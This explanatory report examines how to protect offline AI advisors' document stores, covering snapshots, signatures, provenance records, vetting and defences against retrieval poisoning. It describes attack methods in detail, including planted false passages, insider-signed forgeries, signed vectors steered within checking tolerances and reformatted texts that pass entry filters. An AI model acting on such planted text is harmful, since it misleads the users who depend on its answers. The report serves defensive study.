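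The operators of an isolated advisor can apply these remedies without waiting for publishers. They can save the text the reviewer saw, rather than its address, hold each import for a few days to collect corrections, and avoid importing on a fixed public schedule.

### Why a date filter is not a snapshot

Some search engines can restrict results to pages from before a chosen date. This seems like an easy way to search the web as it was on that date, and researchers have used it to test AI forecasters. They ask a model about events that have already happened and let it search only for pages from before those events. If later information gets through, the model can look up the answer instead of predicting it.

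*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) explains why date-limited searches can return later information. Site owners update pages without changing the publication date, and old articles carry sidebars with current headlines. Search engines also get dates wrong. One search restricted to January through September 2024 returned a page, supposedly from January, about a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October.

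The ranking can leak information about later events even when every page is old. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently returned pages about the city's virology institute, which became internationally famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. The search engine may have ranked those pages highly because of what people later looked for. Paleka and colleagues suggest searching a dated collection with an older encoder, although this may give worse results. Their suggestion is another reason to include the encoder in a snapshot.

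*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often date-filtered searches return pages containing information from after the cutoff date. It used about 390 forecasting questions, with roughly 100 pages for each. On Google, 71% of questions had at least one page with major later information, and 41% had a page that revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. These percentages are approximate because a language model did the scoring, and it agreed exactly with human reviewers on 76% of a sample.

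The leaks made the model look like a much better forecaster than it was. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with the pages that leaked most. All 93 test questions had at least one page revealing the answer, so the effect on an average question would be smaller.

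An isolated advisor cannot use a live search engine, but its operators may use one to build the store. If they download pages "from before 2024" today, they get today's versions, including any later edits and false dates. An attacker who controls a site can put an old date on a new page. To build a store from January 2024, the operators need copies that somebody made by then.

### Replaying and auditing answers

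Freezing also makes mistakes easier to investigate. The original BrowseComp test let research agents, which are AI systems that search many times before answering, search the live web. A higher score could come from a better agent, a better search engine or a change in the web itself. BrowseComp-Plus tests agents on a fixed collection instead, which rules out changes in the web as a cause.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaced the live web with 100,195 saved documents and kept 830 of the questions. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking that the documents supported the answers. Researchers can change one part of a system at a time while the documents stay the same. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection to compare other search methods.

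| Test by | Model | What changed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5 | From keyword search to vector search | 55.9% to 70.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | From vector search to command-line tools that search the files directly | 69.0% to 80.0% |
| Vuong and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Search software, with the same documents and passage vectors | 84.7% to 94.9% |

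In each comparison, searching the same documents in a different way changed the score by 10 to 14 percentage points. An audit record that lists only the documents therefore omits the search method, a large part of what produced the answer.

A fixed collection also helps separate search failures from reasoning failures. GPT-4.1 answered only 14.6% of the questions correctly with keyword search, but 93.5% when Chen and colleagues gave it the relevant documents directly. Most of its errors therefore came from the search. An operator investigating a wrong answer can run the same test by giving the model the right passage and asking again.

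Reproducing an answer exactly also requires the same language model, prompt and settings. Suzuki repeatedly sent identical requests to 14 commercial deployments of language models, and all of them varied their output on at least one request. Twelve changed a conclusion, for example from "Satisfied" to "Not satisfied". Claude Opus 5.5 changed its conclusion on 11 of 70 requests within a day and cited different passages on 23.

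An operator who runs the model on its own machines has more control. Suzuki's system gave identical output at every step, from reading the files to writing the assessment, for all 776 assessments, even after interruptions, on another day or on another machine with the same type of processor. Making the language model's output independent of other requests on the server added 18% to the running time in one test. Suzuki works for the company that sells the system, and nobody outside the company has yet reproduced the result.

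The operators of a frozen store may discover that the brake manual was false from the start. If they have logged the snapshot's root, the question and the retrieved passages for every answer, they can list each answer for which the advisor read the manual. They can then remove the manual, rerun those questions and see which answers change. An unchanged answer may still need review, because the manual could have supported a conclusion that other documents also supported.

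Such a log can conflict with secrecy. Many of the classified systems German describes erase each session, which limits what a later intruder can steal but also removes the record that would show who received a false answer.

### Poisoned documents that stay until the next release

A false page copied into a snapshot stays there until the operators issue a new release, even if someone soon corrects the live version. For example, Wikipedia editors might remove a false edit after 30 minutes, but a store that copied it and updates only every 90 days could keep it available to the advisor for up to 90 days, which is 4,320 times as long. Genuine documents in the store can also become outdated between releases.

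Exact replay doesn't help users notice a false passage. If the passage determines the answer, everyone who asks the same question gets the same wrong reply, and asking again appears to confirm it. The operators need a way for users to report errors, and somebody has to check those reports against sources outside the store.

Operators can also make an emergency release without waiting for the next scheduled one, but deleting the file may not be enough. Suzuki found that adding and then deleting a document in one common search program still changed the keyword rankings, because the software kept the deleted document in its index. A safer procedure is to remove the document, its passages and its vectors, rebuild the index and record a new root. They should keep the old snapshot where the advisor cannot search it, because investigators will need it to replay the advisor's earlier answers.

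## What signatures and provenance records prove

A matching root shows that a snapshot has not changed, but signatures and provenance records are needed to show who supplied and approved each document. The third premise of the case for a restricted store is that operators can use these signatures and records to exclude outsiders' documents. This works if the software refuses every document without a valid signature from an approved key. It works less well if the software only prefers signed documents, and it offers no protection against someone entitled to sign.

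### How a digital signature works

A signer first generates two linked keys, then keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone who needs to check signatures. To sign a document, the signer's software computes the document's hash and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature, which is 64 bytes long in the common Ed25519 scheme. The advisor's software later recomputes the hash and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches. The check fails if anyone has changed even one letter of the document.

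With a sound scheme, even an attacker who can get the signer to sign any number of other documents should also be unable to produce a valid signature for a new one. Nobody has a practical way to forge an Ed25519 signature this way today, although a large enough quantum computer could. *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends quantum-resistant signatures for AI training data. The US National Security Agency wrote it with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

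A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly these bytes. The signer may not have read them. If a workshop's chief engineer signs a brake manual that says "loosen" where it should say "tighten", the signature is valid, and it stays valid after the manufacturer withdraws the manual. The NSA guidance similarly warns that provenance metadata cannot by itself show whether content is true.

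*VectorSmuggle* (2026) traces the method to sigstore, a system for signing software, and to C2PA, a standard for recording the origin and editing history of images, audio and video. A software signature identifies the developer who released a program, and users have usually already decided whether to trust that developer. But the operators of a document store often sign texts they did not write. Their signature might mean that a reviewer checked the content, or only that a clerk imported the file.

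Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, tested what happens when the signer is the attacker. They ran an advisor without network access on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and updated its 950 Wikipedia passages through signed packages. They chose 30 questions that the model had answered correctly, wrote five false passages for each, and signed the new package with the publisher's own key. The device accepted it, and correct answers fell from 30 to 0. The model gave the planted answer 14 times, declined to answer 15 times and gave another answer once. The model was small, and both researchers work for a company that sells software in this field, but the acceptance doesn't depend on either fact, because the package met every condition the device could check.

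*MutMem* (2026) reports a similar outcome for a memory store that keeps signed records of every change. The store accepted all 500 poisoned passages submitted. Its software later labelled all 500 as probably poisoned and signed those labels too, but the labels did not affect whether a passage stayed in the store.

### Refusing, filtering and ranking

Operators can use provenance records in three ways. They can refuse to store unsigned documents. They can store any document but filter search results to those whose records meet a stated rule. Or they can include every document in the search and rank trusted sources higher.

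Refusing unsigned documents is the simplest approach to check, because the store then contains none that a later fault could expose. Filtering is more flexible, because an operator can apply a strict rule to medical questions and a looser one to others, or withdraw a source immediately without deleting anything. But the filter has to run before the software picks the top passages. If the software picks five passages first and an attacker planted all five, the filter removes them all and the model has no passages to use.

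The filter also has to cover text that software derives from the documents. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a filter on LightRAG, a retrieval program that extracts a graph of entities and relationships from the documents and adds descriptions from that graph to the prompt. The filter excluded every document whose hash was missing from an approved list, whether it was genuine or forged. It blocked all the poisoned passages, but some attacks still succeeded, all of them through graph descriptions. When the researchers added a genuine but unregistered amendment to the regulations, its wording also reached the prompt through the graph in 14 of the 16 cases they could measure.

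Low-trust documents can still be retrieved under trust-based ranking, so its effect depends on what else the store contains. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) combined a content check at entry with trust-based ranking and a vote among three language models. An attacker who changed only the formatting of the poisoned documents got all 500 past the entry check. Ranking and voting together then added almost no protection. Attacks succeeded on 62% of questions from Natural Questions, compared with 56% for a system with no defence, and on 85% of questions from HotpotQA, compared with 86%.

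### RAGShield's records, trust scores and labels

Few researchers have worked on defences at the point of entry. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* counted 42 attacks that begin by poisoning the store and only four defences that act mainly there. The first version of *RAGShield* (Patil, April 2026) is a useful example because it combines refusal, filtering and ranking. Patil designed it for government services that answer questions about taxes and benefits. A later version under the same name addresses a different problem.

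Each document carries a provenance record, which Patil calls an attestation, with six parts:

- the SHA-256 hash of the text, computed after software has stripped out hidden characters
- the name of the source
- the source's trust score
- the fingerprint of the signing key
- the time of signing
- a signature over the hash, the source name and the time

The signature does not cover the trust score, so somebody could raise the score without invalidating the signature, and software that reads the score from the record would accept it. It is safer to look up the score by the signed source name in a list that the operators protect separately.

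The scores depend on the legal standing of the source. The Federal Register and the US Code get 1.0, agency publications such as those from the tax authority (IRS) get 0.8, and reports by the Government Accountability Office get 0.6. Public comments get 0.3, and unsigned older material gets 0.1. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists other signals operators could use, including citation counts, institutional affiliation and topical match. A score based on the signer is harder to manipulate than one based on topical match, because an attacker can write a document to match a topic.

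RAGShield ranks passages by multiplying similarity by trust:

score = similarity × trust^α

The exponent α sets how much trust counts. At α = 0 it has no effect. Suppose someone asks about a tax deduction and the store holds three relevant documents with these invented similarities:

| Document | Similarity | Trust | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False public comment | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
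| Correct IRS page | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| False document from an insider with a Federal Register key | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Raising α pushes the false comment below the IRS page, but it also widens the lead of the insider's document and heavily penalizes honest sources with low trust scores. At α = 1, any IRS page with a similarity of 0.34 or more outranks a public comment at 0.90. Irrelevant passages can easily reach 0.34. In the Raspberry Pi tests by Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, which used a different encoder from Patil's, the best match for questions outside the store's subjects averaged 0.44. With trust scores this far apart, ranking almost filters out low-trust sources wherever there are many official pages. A more relevant document can still outrank a more trusted one if their trust scores are closer. For example, a false memo with a trust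 score of 0.6 would score 0.54 and outrank the IRS page.

For sensitive questions, RAGShield admits only sources that meet a minimum trust score, which is 0.8 for legal and medical questions and 0.6 for financial questions.

The design also gives text a taint label, from "untainted" to "adversarial", based on how trusted it is. A passage takes its document's label, a prompt takes the worst label among its passages, and the answer takes the worse of the prompt's label and the question's. One public comment among five passages is therefore enough to lower the answer's label, as in Biba's low-water-mark policy.

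Patil proves that a label can never improve as text moves through the system, which follows directly from the rule that each output takes the worst label among its inputs. The proof doesn't cover whether the original label was right. If an insider adds a false document, it is labelled untainted, and so are answers that rely on it.

Labels also need software to enforce them. RAGShield can block or flag an answer, but it also writes trust information into the prompt and relies on the model to use it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found in *Cordon-MAS* that models can notice a contradiction among retrieved passages and still act on the poisoned claim. In their own design, as Mohanty and colleagues describe it, one model extracts claims from the documents and another checks the claims against each other. The model that writes the answer receives only the claims that pass, never the retrieved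 text. Yu and colleagues report that this cut attack success by 92.4% relative to a system with no defence.

### RAGShield's test results

Patil tested the design on 500 passages from Natural Questions, with 63 attack documents and 200 questions. In a later test, an insider changed one number in each of 20 documents already in the store, for example from 1788 to 1789.

| Attack | Documents | No defence | Signature checks only | Full RAGShield |
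|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a signature | 15 | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 10 | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden text in a signed file | 8 | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid signature | 10 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Insider who knows the defence | 20 | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Insider who edits existing documents | 20 | not reported | not reported | 17.5% |

Signature checks stopped every outsider but had no effect on insiders who added documents. The full system blocked those insiders because it also compares each new document with trusted ones already in the store. When Patil ran the comparison without the signature checks, it still blocked everything in the first five rows, so this test gives no evidence that signatures add protection beyond the comparison. Varying α from 0 to 3 changed nothing, so the ranking formula had no measurable effect either.

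The in-place edits got through because the comparison does not run on documents already in the store. They also removed the correct version, so it no longer competed with the false text. Patil proposes recording a hash of every document when the system goes into service. A snapshot with a protected root already has this safeguard, so the insider would have to get the altered document into the next release.

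Patil also tried installing the defence on a store that already contained false documents. With up to 2% of the store poisoned, no attacks succeeded. At 5% poisoned, the success rate was 5.7%, and at 10%, 15% and 20% it was 12.9%. The reported counts and error margins imply about 228 documents and 70 questions, so 5.7% is only four questions and 12.9% is nine. Patil attributes the plateau to checks that still worked. But in the main test, 8% to 13% of attacks on the undefended system succeeded, so 12.9% could equally mean that the defence had stopped helping.

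If an operator introduces signing late and signs an existing store in bulk, every planted document in it gets a valid signature. RAGShield's transitional rules carry the same risk. They give a document a trust score of up to 0.5 if it came from a web address over an encrypted connection, and up to 0.6 if the operators recorded its hash at entry. Someone who buys a lapsed domain can meet both conditions, and their document would then rank above a properly signed public comment that is equally similar to the query.

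There are several reasons not to rely on the exact percentages. Patil is RAGShield's only author, and Kapelinski and Kreutz, in *RAGtrap*, found no released software that others could test. Patil simulated the signatures with HMAC, which uses the same secret key to create and check a code, so any machine able to check a document could also forge one. The two rival defences in the paper were Patil's own simplified versions. Even without a defence, the attacks succeeded far less often than PoisonedRAG's. Each test spread between 8 and 20 attack documents over 200 questions, so most questions probably had no false document aimed at them.

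The finding about signatures depends little on this evidence. By definition, a signature check blocks outsiders who lack a key but not insiders who have one.

### Why signing 99% of a store doesn't cut attacks a hundredfold

Patil also states a theorem for outsiders who cannot produce valid signatures. If p is the share of documents in the store with valid signatures, then:

attack success ≤ (1 − p) × baseline

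Signing 99% of a store does not guarantee that the success rate of attacks will fall to a hundredth or less of the rate without the defence.

In the first step of the proof, the software rejects every unsigned document, so an outside attacker gets nothing in and the success rate is zero, whether p is 0.99 or 0.10. In the next step, the attacker adds poison to the unsigned part of the store, which is possible only if the software admits unsigned documents. The conclusion that success shrinks in proportion to the unsigned share rests on the assumption that a document's influence on answers depends on its share of the store. But retrieval picks passages for their similarity to the question, and an attacker writes them to be similar.

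Published attacks provide a direct check. Kapelinski and Kreutz repeated the PoisonedRAG attack with 500 planted passages and a store of 2,681,468 genuine ones. Suppose the operators had signed every genuine passage and still admitted unsigned ones:

p = 2,681,468 / 2,681,968 = 0.9998

(1 − p) × 98% = 0.018%

Under the theorem, an attacker should succeed on fewer than one in 5,000 questions. In the test, the model gave the attacker's answer to 98 of 100. Mohanty and colleagues found a 79% success rate using different models, with the same number of poisoned passages in a store of the same size. Neither store had signatures. Signing the genuine passages would not change what the model reads if the software admits unsigned passages and treats them like any others.

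The proportional rule would be right only if each question had exactly one relevant document, the attacker could edit unsigned documents but not add any, and the targets were a random sample of questions. These conditions are unusual, and real attackers choose their targets rather than picking them at random.

A sound limit counts questions instead of documents. Let r be the share of targeted questions for which the software may retrieve an unsigned passage. Outsiders can then succeed through planted text on at most that share:

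attack success ≤ r

If unsigned material is barred from legal and medical questions, and those make up 30% of the questions under attack, then r is 0.7, no matter how few unsigned documents the store contains. Refusing all unsigned documents makes r zero, provided the store didn't already contain text from outsiders.

### Signed vectors that don't match their text

Publishers often compute a store's vectors in advance to save time, and a signature on the whole package covers them too. The signature doesn't prove that the vectors were computed from the text. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) describes an attacker who ships text that would pass any reviewer but attaches vectors that make the wrong passage rank first.

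The obvious check is to recompute each vector from its text and compare. Honest vectors can differ slightly between machines, so the check has to allow some deviation, and an attacker can use that allowance. Suppose the right passage is 40 degrees from the question and its nearest rival is 45 degrees away. The margin is 5 degrees. If the check tolerates 8 degrees, the attacker can turn the rival's vector to 37 degrees from the question, and the rival moves into first place. The general rule is:

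share of questions exposed = share with a margin smaller than the tolerated angle

With two common encoders, a tolerance of 2.6 degrees exposed 25% and 17% of questions, and a tolerance of 8.1 degrees exposed 75% and 55%. A tolerance of 25.3 degrees, wide enough to accept nearly all vectors honestly computed with fast low-precision arithmetic, exposed at least 98% of questions.

To measure the effect on answers, the researchers also added a note saying that the requested information was not in the collection, and gave it a vector close to each question. Under the 25-degree tolerance, the note reached the model for 94 of 100 questions, and correct answers fell from 75 to 39. Under a 2.6-degree tolerance, it reached the model for only two.

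Operators can avoid the problem by discarding the publisher's vectors and computing their own from the signed text. Computing them took 73 seconds for 1,745 passages on the Raspberry Pi and under five minutes for 57,638 documents on a laptop.

### Stolen keys and who may sign

A thief who copies a private key can sign anything, and the signatures pass the same test as the owner's. Operators respond by revoking the key, which means instructing the software to stop accepting it. In their first study, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis showed how much a basic check can miss. They tried nine invalid update packages on a verifier that checked only signatures and hashes. It rejected the three with an unknown key, an altered passage or a mismatched index. It accepted the other six:

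- an older package
- a second issue of the current one
- an expired one
- one built for a different encoder
- one signed with a revoked key
- one signed with a revoked key but labelled with the current key's name

A fuller verifier that also checked version numbers, expiry dates, compatibility and revocation rejected all nine with almost no extra delay. An early draft had accepted the mislabelled package because it allowed a signature from any key on file but checked revocation only for the key the package named.

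An isolated advisor can't check online whether a signing key has been revoked, so somebody has to bring it the revocation list. The delay matters less because a thief outside the network who has stolen a key must send documents by the same route, and operators can begin every transfer with the latest list. Operators still have to notice if transfers stop arriving, since version numbers can show that a package is old but not that a newer one has been withheld. Expiry dates help with this if the advisor's clock is right.

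When a signing key is stolen and revoked, operators must decide what to do with the documents it signed before the theft. The date in a record does not reliably identify those documents, because the signer's own software writes the date and a thief can backdate it. The NSA guidance recommends a signed log that lets people add entries but not remove them. If the thief cannot tamper with the log, operators can keep the documents it listed before the theft and review the rest.

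The guidance also says that whoever revises a piece of data should sign the revision, and that organisations should protect data against insiders from the moment they take it in. A personal signature makes it possible to find the person responsible for a false document, which may deter some insiders, but finding the culprit afterwards doesn't prevent the harm. Patil's estimate of how well RAGShield handles insiders counts an attack as defended even if it succeeds, as long as investigators later identify the culprit. If the content checks stop half of all attacks and investigators trace 90% of the rest, the formula gives a defence rate of 95%, although half the attacks reached users.

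Requiring several signatures gives better protection against stolen keys. Suppose three people may sign, and each has a 2% chance of having their key stolen in a given year. If one signature is enough, the chance that a thief can approve a document is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. If the software requires two, the chance is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or 0.12%. These figures assume that the thefts are independent. If all three people store their keys in the same office, a single break-in could give a thief enough keys to approve a document. Two honest signers can also believe the same false document and sign it.

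In their second study, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested update rules that require several editors to sign before an existing passage can be changed or deleted. Combined with revocation and a log, these rules rejected all 12 of the structural attacks they tried, which target the update process rather than the content. But one person with an ordinary key can still add a new passage, which is all the PoisonedRAG attack requires. Operators worried about insiders should therefore require a second signature for additions too.

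### Removing a source after an attack

Provenance records also help after something has gone wrong. RAGtrap, a system by Kapelinski and Kreutz, signs an entry for each passage as it enters the store. The entry gives the passage's web address, supplier and hash, and the time. RAGtrap indexes the entries by hash and the passages by source, so an investigator with a suspicious passage can look up who supplied it and then delete everything else from that supplier.

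The lookup took 79 microseconds. Using a language model to judge each suspicious passage took 1.7 seconds, about 21,000 times as long, but that method also works on stores without any records. To test removal, the researchers built 206 documents, each containing genuine passages and three poisoned ones. Deleting every affected document removed 1,290 passages, 672 of them genuine, while deleting by source removed only the 618 poisoned passages.

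That perfect score follows from the set-up, in which the researchers gave all the poisoned passages one attacker's name and the genuine passages other names. In practice, a compromised source may also have supplied much good material. RAGtrap treats all pages on one web domain as a single source, so an operator who found one false edit in a copy of Wikipedia and removed the source would lose the whole encyclopedia. To remove only one article or one day's import, the operator would need records of which article and import each passage came from.

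Kapelinski and Kreutz acknowledge that RAGtrap does not detect poisoning, so somebody has to notice a bad answer first, and that it matches only exact text. It traced 99% of the poisoned passages when the text was unchanged, but 50% when the researchers altered half of the passages, as might happen if an investigator copies text from a screen. If two sources supplied identical text, it attributes the text to neither. Logging the identifier of every retrieved passage avoids most of the failed matches, because the investigator can then fetch the stored copy.

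The design also depends on the honesty of whoever holds the signing key. An insider with that key can add a false passage under the name of a respected source, and an investigation would then lead to the wrong supplier. The researchers suggest splitting the key among several people.

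## What vetting catches and what stays in approved sources

A signature can show who approved a document, but a reviewer still has to judge its contents. The fourth premise of the case for a restricted store is that this review catches whatever gets past the checks on origin, including false documents from insiders with valid keys. Vetting can remove most bad documents, but it is unlikely to remove all of them from a large store, and even respected sources publish errors that reviewers can't easily spot.

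### Approving sources and approving documents

Operators can approve a source, such as a journal or an agency, and admit everything it publishes, or they can have someone read each document. Approving sources takes far less work. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per document, reading a million documents takes about 167,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for more than 80 people.

Approving a source lets in its bad articles along with the good ones. In August 2025 the journal *Medicine* retracted a case report about a man whose heart was supposedly in his abdomen. According to Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that covers withdrawn research, critics suspected that the images came from a 2015 satirical paper. The journal also retracted five other papers from that year with shared authors. An operator who had approved *Medicine* could have imported all six before they were retracted.

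A source's standing can also change. *Scientific Reports* became the world's largest journal by number of articles in 2016. In October 2026, its editor-in-chief confirmed that the US National Library of Medicine had stopped indexing the journal's new articles during a review. An operator who approved the journal years ago has to decide what to do with the articles already in the store.

Reading each document can catch problems that source approval misses, but only those visible on the page. A doctor can notice a heart shown in the wrong place, but cannot tell from a table of blood pressures whether they were measured or made up.

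Reviewers also miss visible errors. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon sent 304 open-access publishers a paper with mistakes so serious that any competent reviewer should have rejected it, and 157 accepted it. Critics disputed his method, and some of those publishers may hardly have reviewed the paper. But an operator who treats "peer-reviewed" as proof that somebody checked a document is trusting publishers like these to have done so.

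### How many poisoned documents survive a check

Suppose an attacker submits n poisoned documents and a check catches each one with probability c, independently of the others. Then:

chance that at least one survives = 1 − cⁿ

If a check independently catches each of 100 poisoned documents with 95% probability, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. To bring that chance below 1%, the check has to catch about 99.99% of poisoned documents.

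| Catch rate | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 15 | over 99.99% |
| 95% | 5 | 99.4% |
| 99% | 1 | 63.4% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 1.0% |

Published detectors fall in the upper half of this table. *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that examines the internal activity of a reranker. In the paper's tests, it recognised more than 85% of the poisoned sets of passages and located more than 88% of the suspicious passages.

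If operators combine two independent checks that each catch 95% of bad documents, the two together catch 99.75%, and the chance that at least one of 100 bad documents gets through falls to 22%. A third such check lowers it to 1.2%. These figures hold only if a document that gets past one check is no more likely to get past the others. Two filters that both look for odd wording will probably miss the same well-written forgery.

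The documents are unlikely to be independent of each other either, because an attacker can use one trick in all of them, such as the formatting change that defeated TriShieldRAG's entry check. If a check has a 95% chance of recognising the trick, it will usually stop all 100 documents, but 5% of the time it will let them all through. The average is still five survivors. The risk that every document gets through is larger if the attacker can obtain the same software, because they can keep rewriting a draft until it passes.

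A planted document that passes vetting harms only the questions it bears on. If the attacker wrote one document for each of 100 questions and five survive, five questions are exposed. If the attacker instead wrote five documents for each of 20 questions, five survivors leave an average of 4.5 questions with at least one planted document, and usually only one. This helps the operator, because older attacks that relied on five texts worked much less well with one. But a single surviving document can still do serious harm if, for example, it gives a wrong brake setting for a truck that the whole army drives.

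### False alarms

Checks also reject sound documents. If 100 documents in a store of a million are poisoned, a check with a 1% false-alarm rate rejects about 10,000 sound documents. If it catches 95 of the poisoned ones, only about one in 106 of the documents it flags is poisoned.

An operator can discard every flagged document and lose 1% of the store, or have people review them. At ten minutes each, the flagged documents take about 1,700 hours to review, a hundredth of the time needed to read the whole store. Filtering followed by human review therefore looks practical, but a reviewer who has just cleared a hundred false alarms in a row may stop paying attention and clear the next document too.

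A language model could do the reading instead, but one that is simply asked to find errors flags far too many articles. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open models whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors" in their methods, and instructed the models to leave out anything they were unsure about. They still reported errors in 58% to 100% of the articles, depending on the model and the journal.

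Thelwall checked 30 of the articles by hand and found plausible problems in two, both too complex to settle. Other complaints were wrong or concerned slips such as a missing decimal point, though that can matter a great deal in a dosage table. Even at the lowest flagging rate, an operator who rejected every flagged article would lose more than half the store. All three models date from 2025, and a stronger model with a more specific request would probably do better.

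### What automated filters stop

The widest comparison of defences is *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025). It tests 13 attacks against seven defences, using GPT-4o-mini as the language model and five retrieved passages for each question.

Two of the defences are simple filters. A perplexity filter removes text to which a language model assigns a low probability, such as strings of random characters. A norm filter removes passages whose vectors are unusually long. Another defence, TrustRAG, checks the retrieved passages for typical features of poisoned texts and compares the passages with information from the language model's training.

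Zhang and colleagues also tried enlarging the store instead of filtering it. They tested a medium and a large version, each with added texts that contain the correct answers. The table gives the attack success rates on Natural Questions.

| Planted texts | No defence | Perplexity filter | Norm filter | TrustRAG | More correct texts (medium) | More correct texts (large) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
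| False claims (PoisonedRAG) | 62% | 60% | 61% | 5% | 11% | 3% |
| False claims that call the right answer outdated | 88% | 89% | 89% | 4% | 50% | 20% |
| Instructions | 94% | 94% | 94% | 3% | 16% | 8% |

The simple filters did almost nothing, because the planted texts are ordinary, fluent prose. TrustRAG did much better, but it can also lower accuracy. In the test of one of the 13 attacks, the share of answers scored as correct fell from 99% to 82% with TrustRAG in place. None of that attack's texts reached the model, so the defence itself caused the drop. TrustRAG also relies on the model's own knowledge, which is a weakness when the document store covers subjects that the model's training doesn't.

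The extra correct texts worked about as well as TrustRAG against two of the three attacks. With the original store, the system retrieved only one passage with the right answer for most questions, so there was little to counter the planted texts. A strict approval process can make this worse. If an operator admits one official manual on a subject and rejects four decent commentaries, only the manual can contradict a forged document that gets through.

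### Methods with a mathematical guarantee

Two methods from 2026 come with proofs. Both act on the few passages retrieved for a question, before they reach the model, and both assume that only a minority of those passages are bad. That assumption can fail for a question that an attacker has targeted, even if the store is almost entirely clean.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, retrieve eight passages and form every possible group of three. Software turns each group into a vector and looks for the group at the centre of the tightest cluster containing more than half of all the groups. The model then receives a weighted average of the vectors in that central group instead of the passages themselves. The guarantee needs more than half of the groups to be free of poison. With K passages, b of them bad, and groups of n:

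C(K − b, n) > ½ × C(K, n)

C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from K, so eight passages give C(8, 3) = 56 groups of three. The guarantee holds with one bad passage, which leaves 35 clean groups, but not with two, which leave only 20.

The proof limits how far poison can turn the averaged vector, but doesn't directly limit how much the answer can change. In one of the main tests, with Natural Questions and a small Mistral model, the limit averaged about 70 degrees (1.23 radians). Vectors that far apart have a similarity of only 0.33, so the meaning could change a lot within the limit. The measured results were better than the guarantee. On the same questions and model, attack success fell from 46% to 1%, and correct answers under attack rose from 26% to 62%.

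*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate encoder that the attacker cannot query. The encoder reads the question alone, then with each of ten passages, and the software records how each passage changes the encoder's internal state. The software subtracts the average change from each of these changes, finds a robust centre of the results, drops the passages furthest from it and gives the language model at most five.

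The proof requires fewer than half of the passages to be bad, so up to four in ten. It also requires the honest passages to resemble each other closely and every bad one to stand apart from them. Combining two of the proof's conditions shows how closely. If k is the number of passages, b the number of bad ones, and D the distance between the centre of the honest passages and the centre of the bad ones, then:

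largest distance between two honest passages < D × b(k − 2b) / k²

With ten passages, this is 8% of D if one is bad, 12% if two or three are, and 8% if four are. Honest passages about the same question probably differ by more than that in most searches, since some answer the question and others only mention its subject. Quan and colleagues accept that some false documents won't differ from honest ones in the way the proof requires.

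Again, the tests are more useful than the theorem. When one passage in ten was bad, attacks succeeded on 24% to 65% of questions without the defence and on 3% to 11% with it. With two bad passages, the success rate against the defence stayed below 14%. With four, which the theorem's majority condition still allows, the defended model gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one, so at least one of the theorem's other conditions must have failed. The defence also lowered accuracy by up to 15 percentage points when there was no attack, although in some tests accuracy did not fall.

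Vetting at entry makes the majority condition easier to meet. Suppose an attacker submits five documents for one question and the entry check has a 95% chance of catching each, independently. The chance that two or more get through is 2.3%, so a method that can handle one bad passage would almost always be enough. But if honest sources repeat the same mistake, the mistake is the majority view, and these methods may discard the one correct passage.

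### Comparing the figures in different sources

Similarity checks are particularly weak at detecting changed numbers, which is the focus of Patil's later version of RAGShield. A passage's vector mostly represents its topic, and changing a tax deduction by $50,000 doesn't change the topic. In Patil's test, the old and new versions had a similarity of 0.9998, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

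The new version therefore reads the numbers themselves. It works in four steps:

1. Software finds the dollar amounts and percentages in a document by matching text patterns.
2. It links each value to what the value describes, such as the standard deduction for a single filer. If the sentence doesn't name it, the software looks at the sentences around it.
3. It looks up the same item in a register of values from other documents. If three sources give $15,000 and the new document gives $15,500, the software blocks the passage and uses one with the agreed value.
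4. It compares any change with a calendar. The US tax authority announces new values in October or November, so a change in April raises an alarm.

Patil tested this on 2,742 passages from five real tax publications, with 430 altered figures. Most changes were between $1 and $1,000. A second test used 100 altered figures in a store built mostly from Wikipedia, and in a third, Patil tried to evade the new check.

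| Test | Altered figures | Missed by similarity checks | Missed by comparing values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax publications | 430 | 82% | 0% |
| Wikipedia passages with some government text | 100 | 79–90% | 0% |
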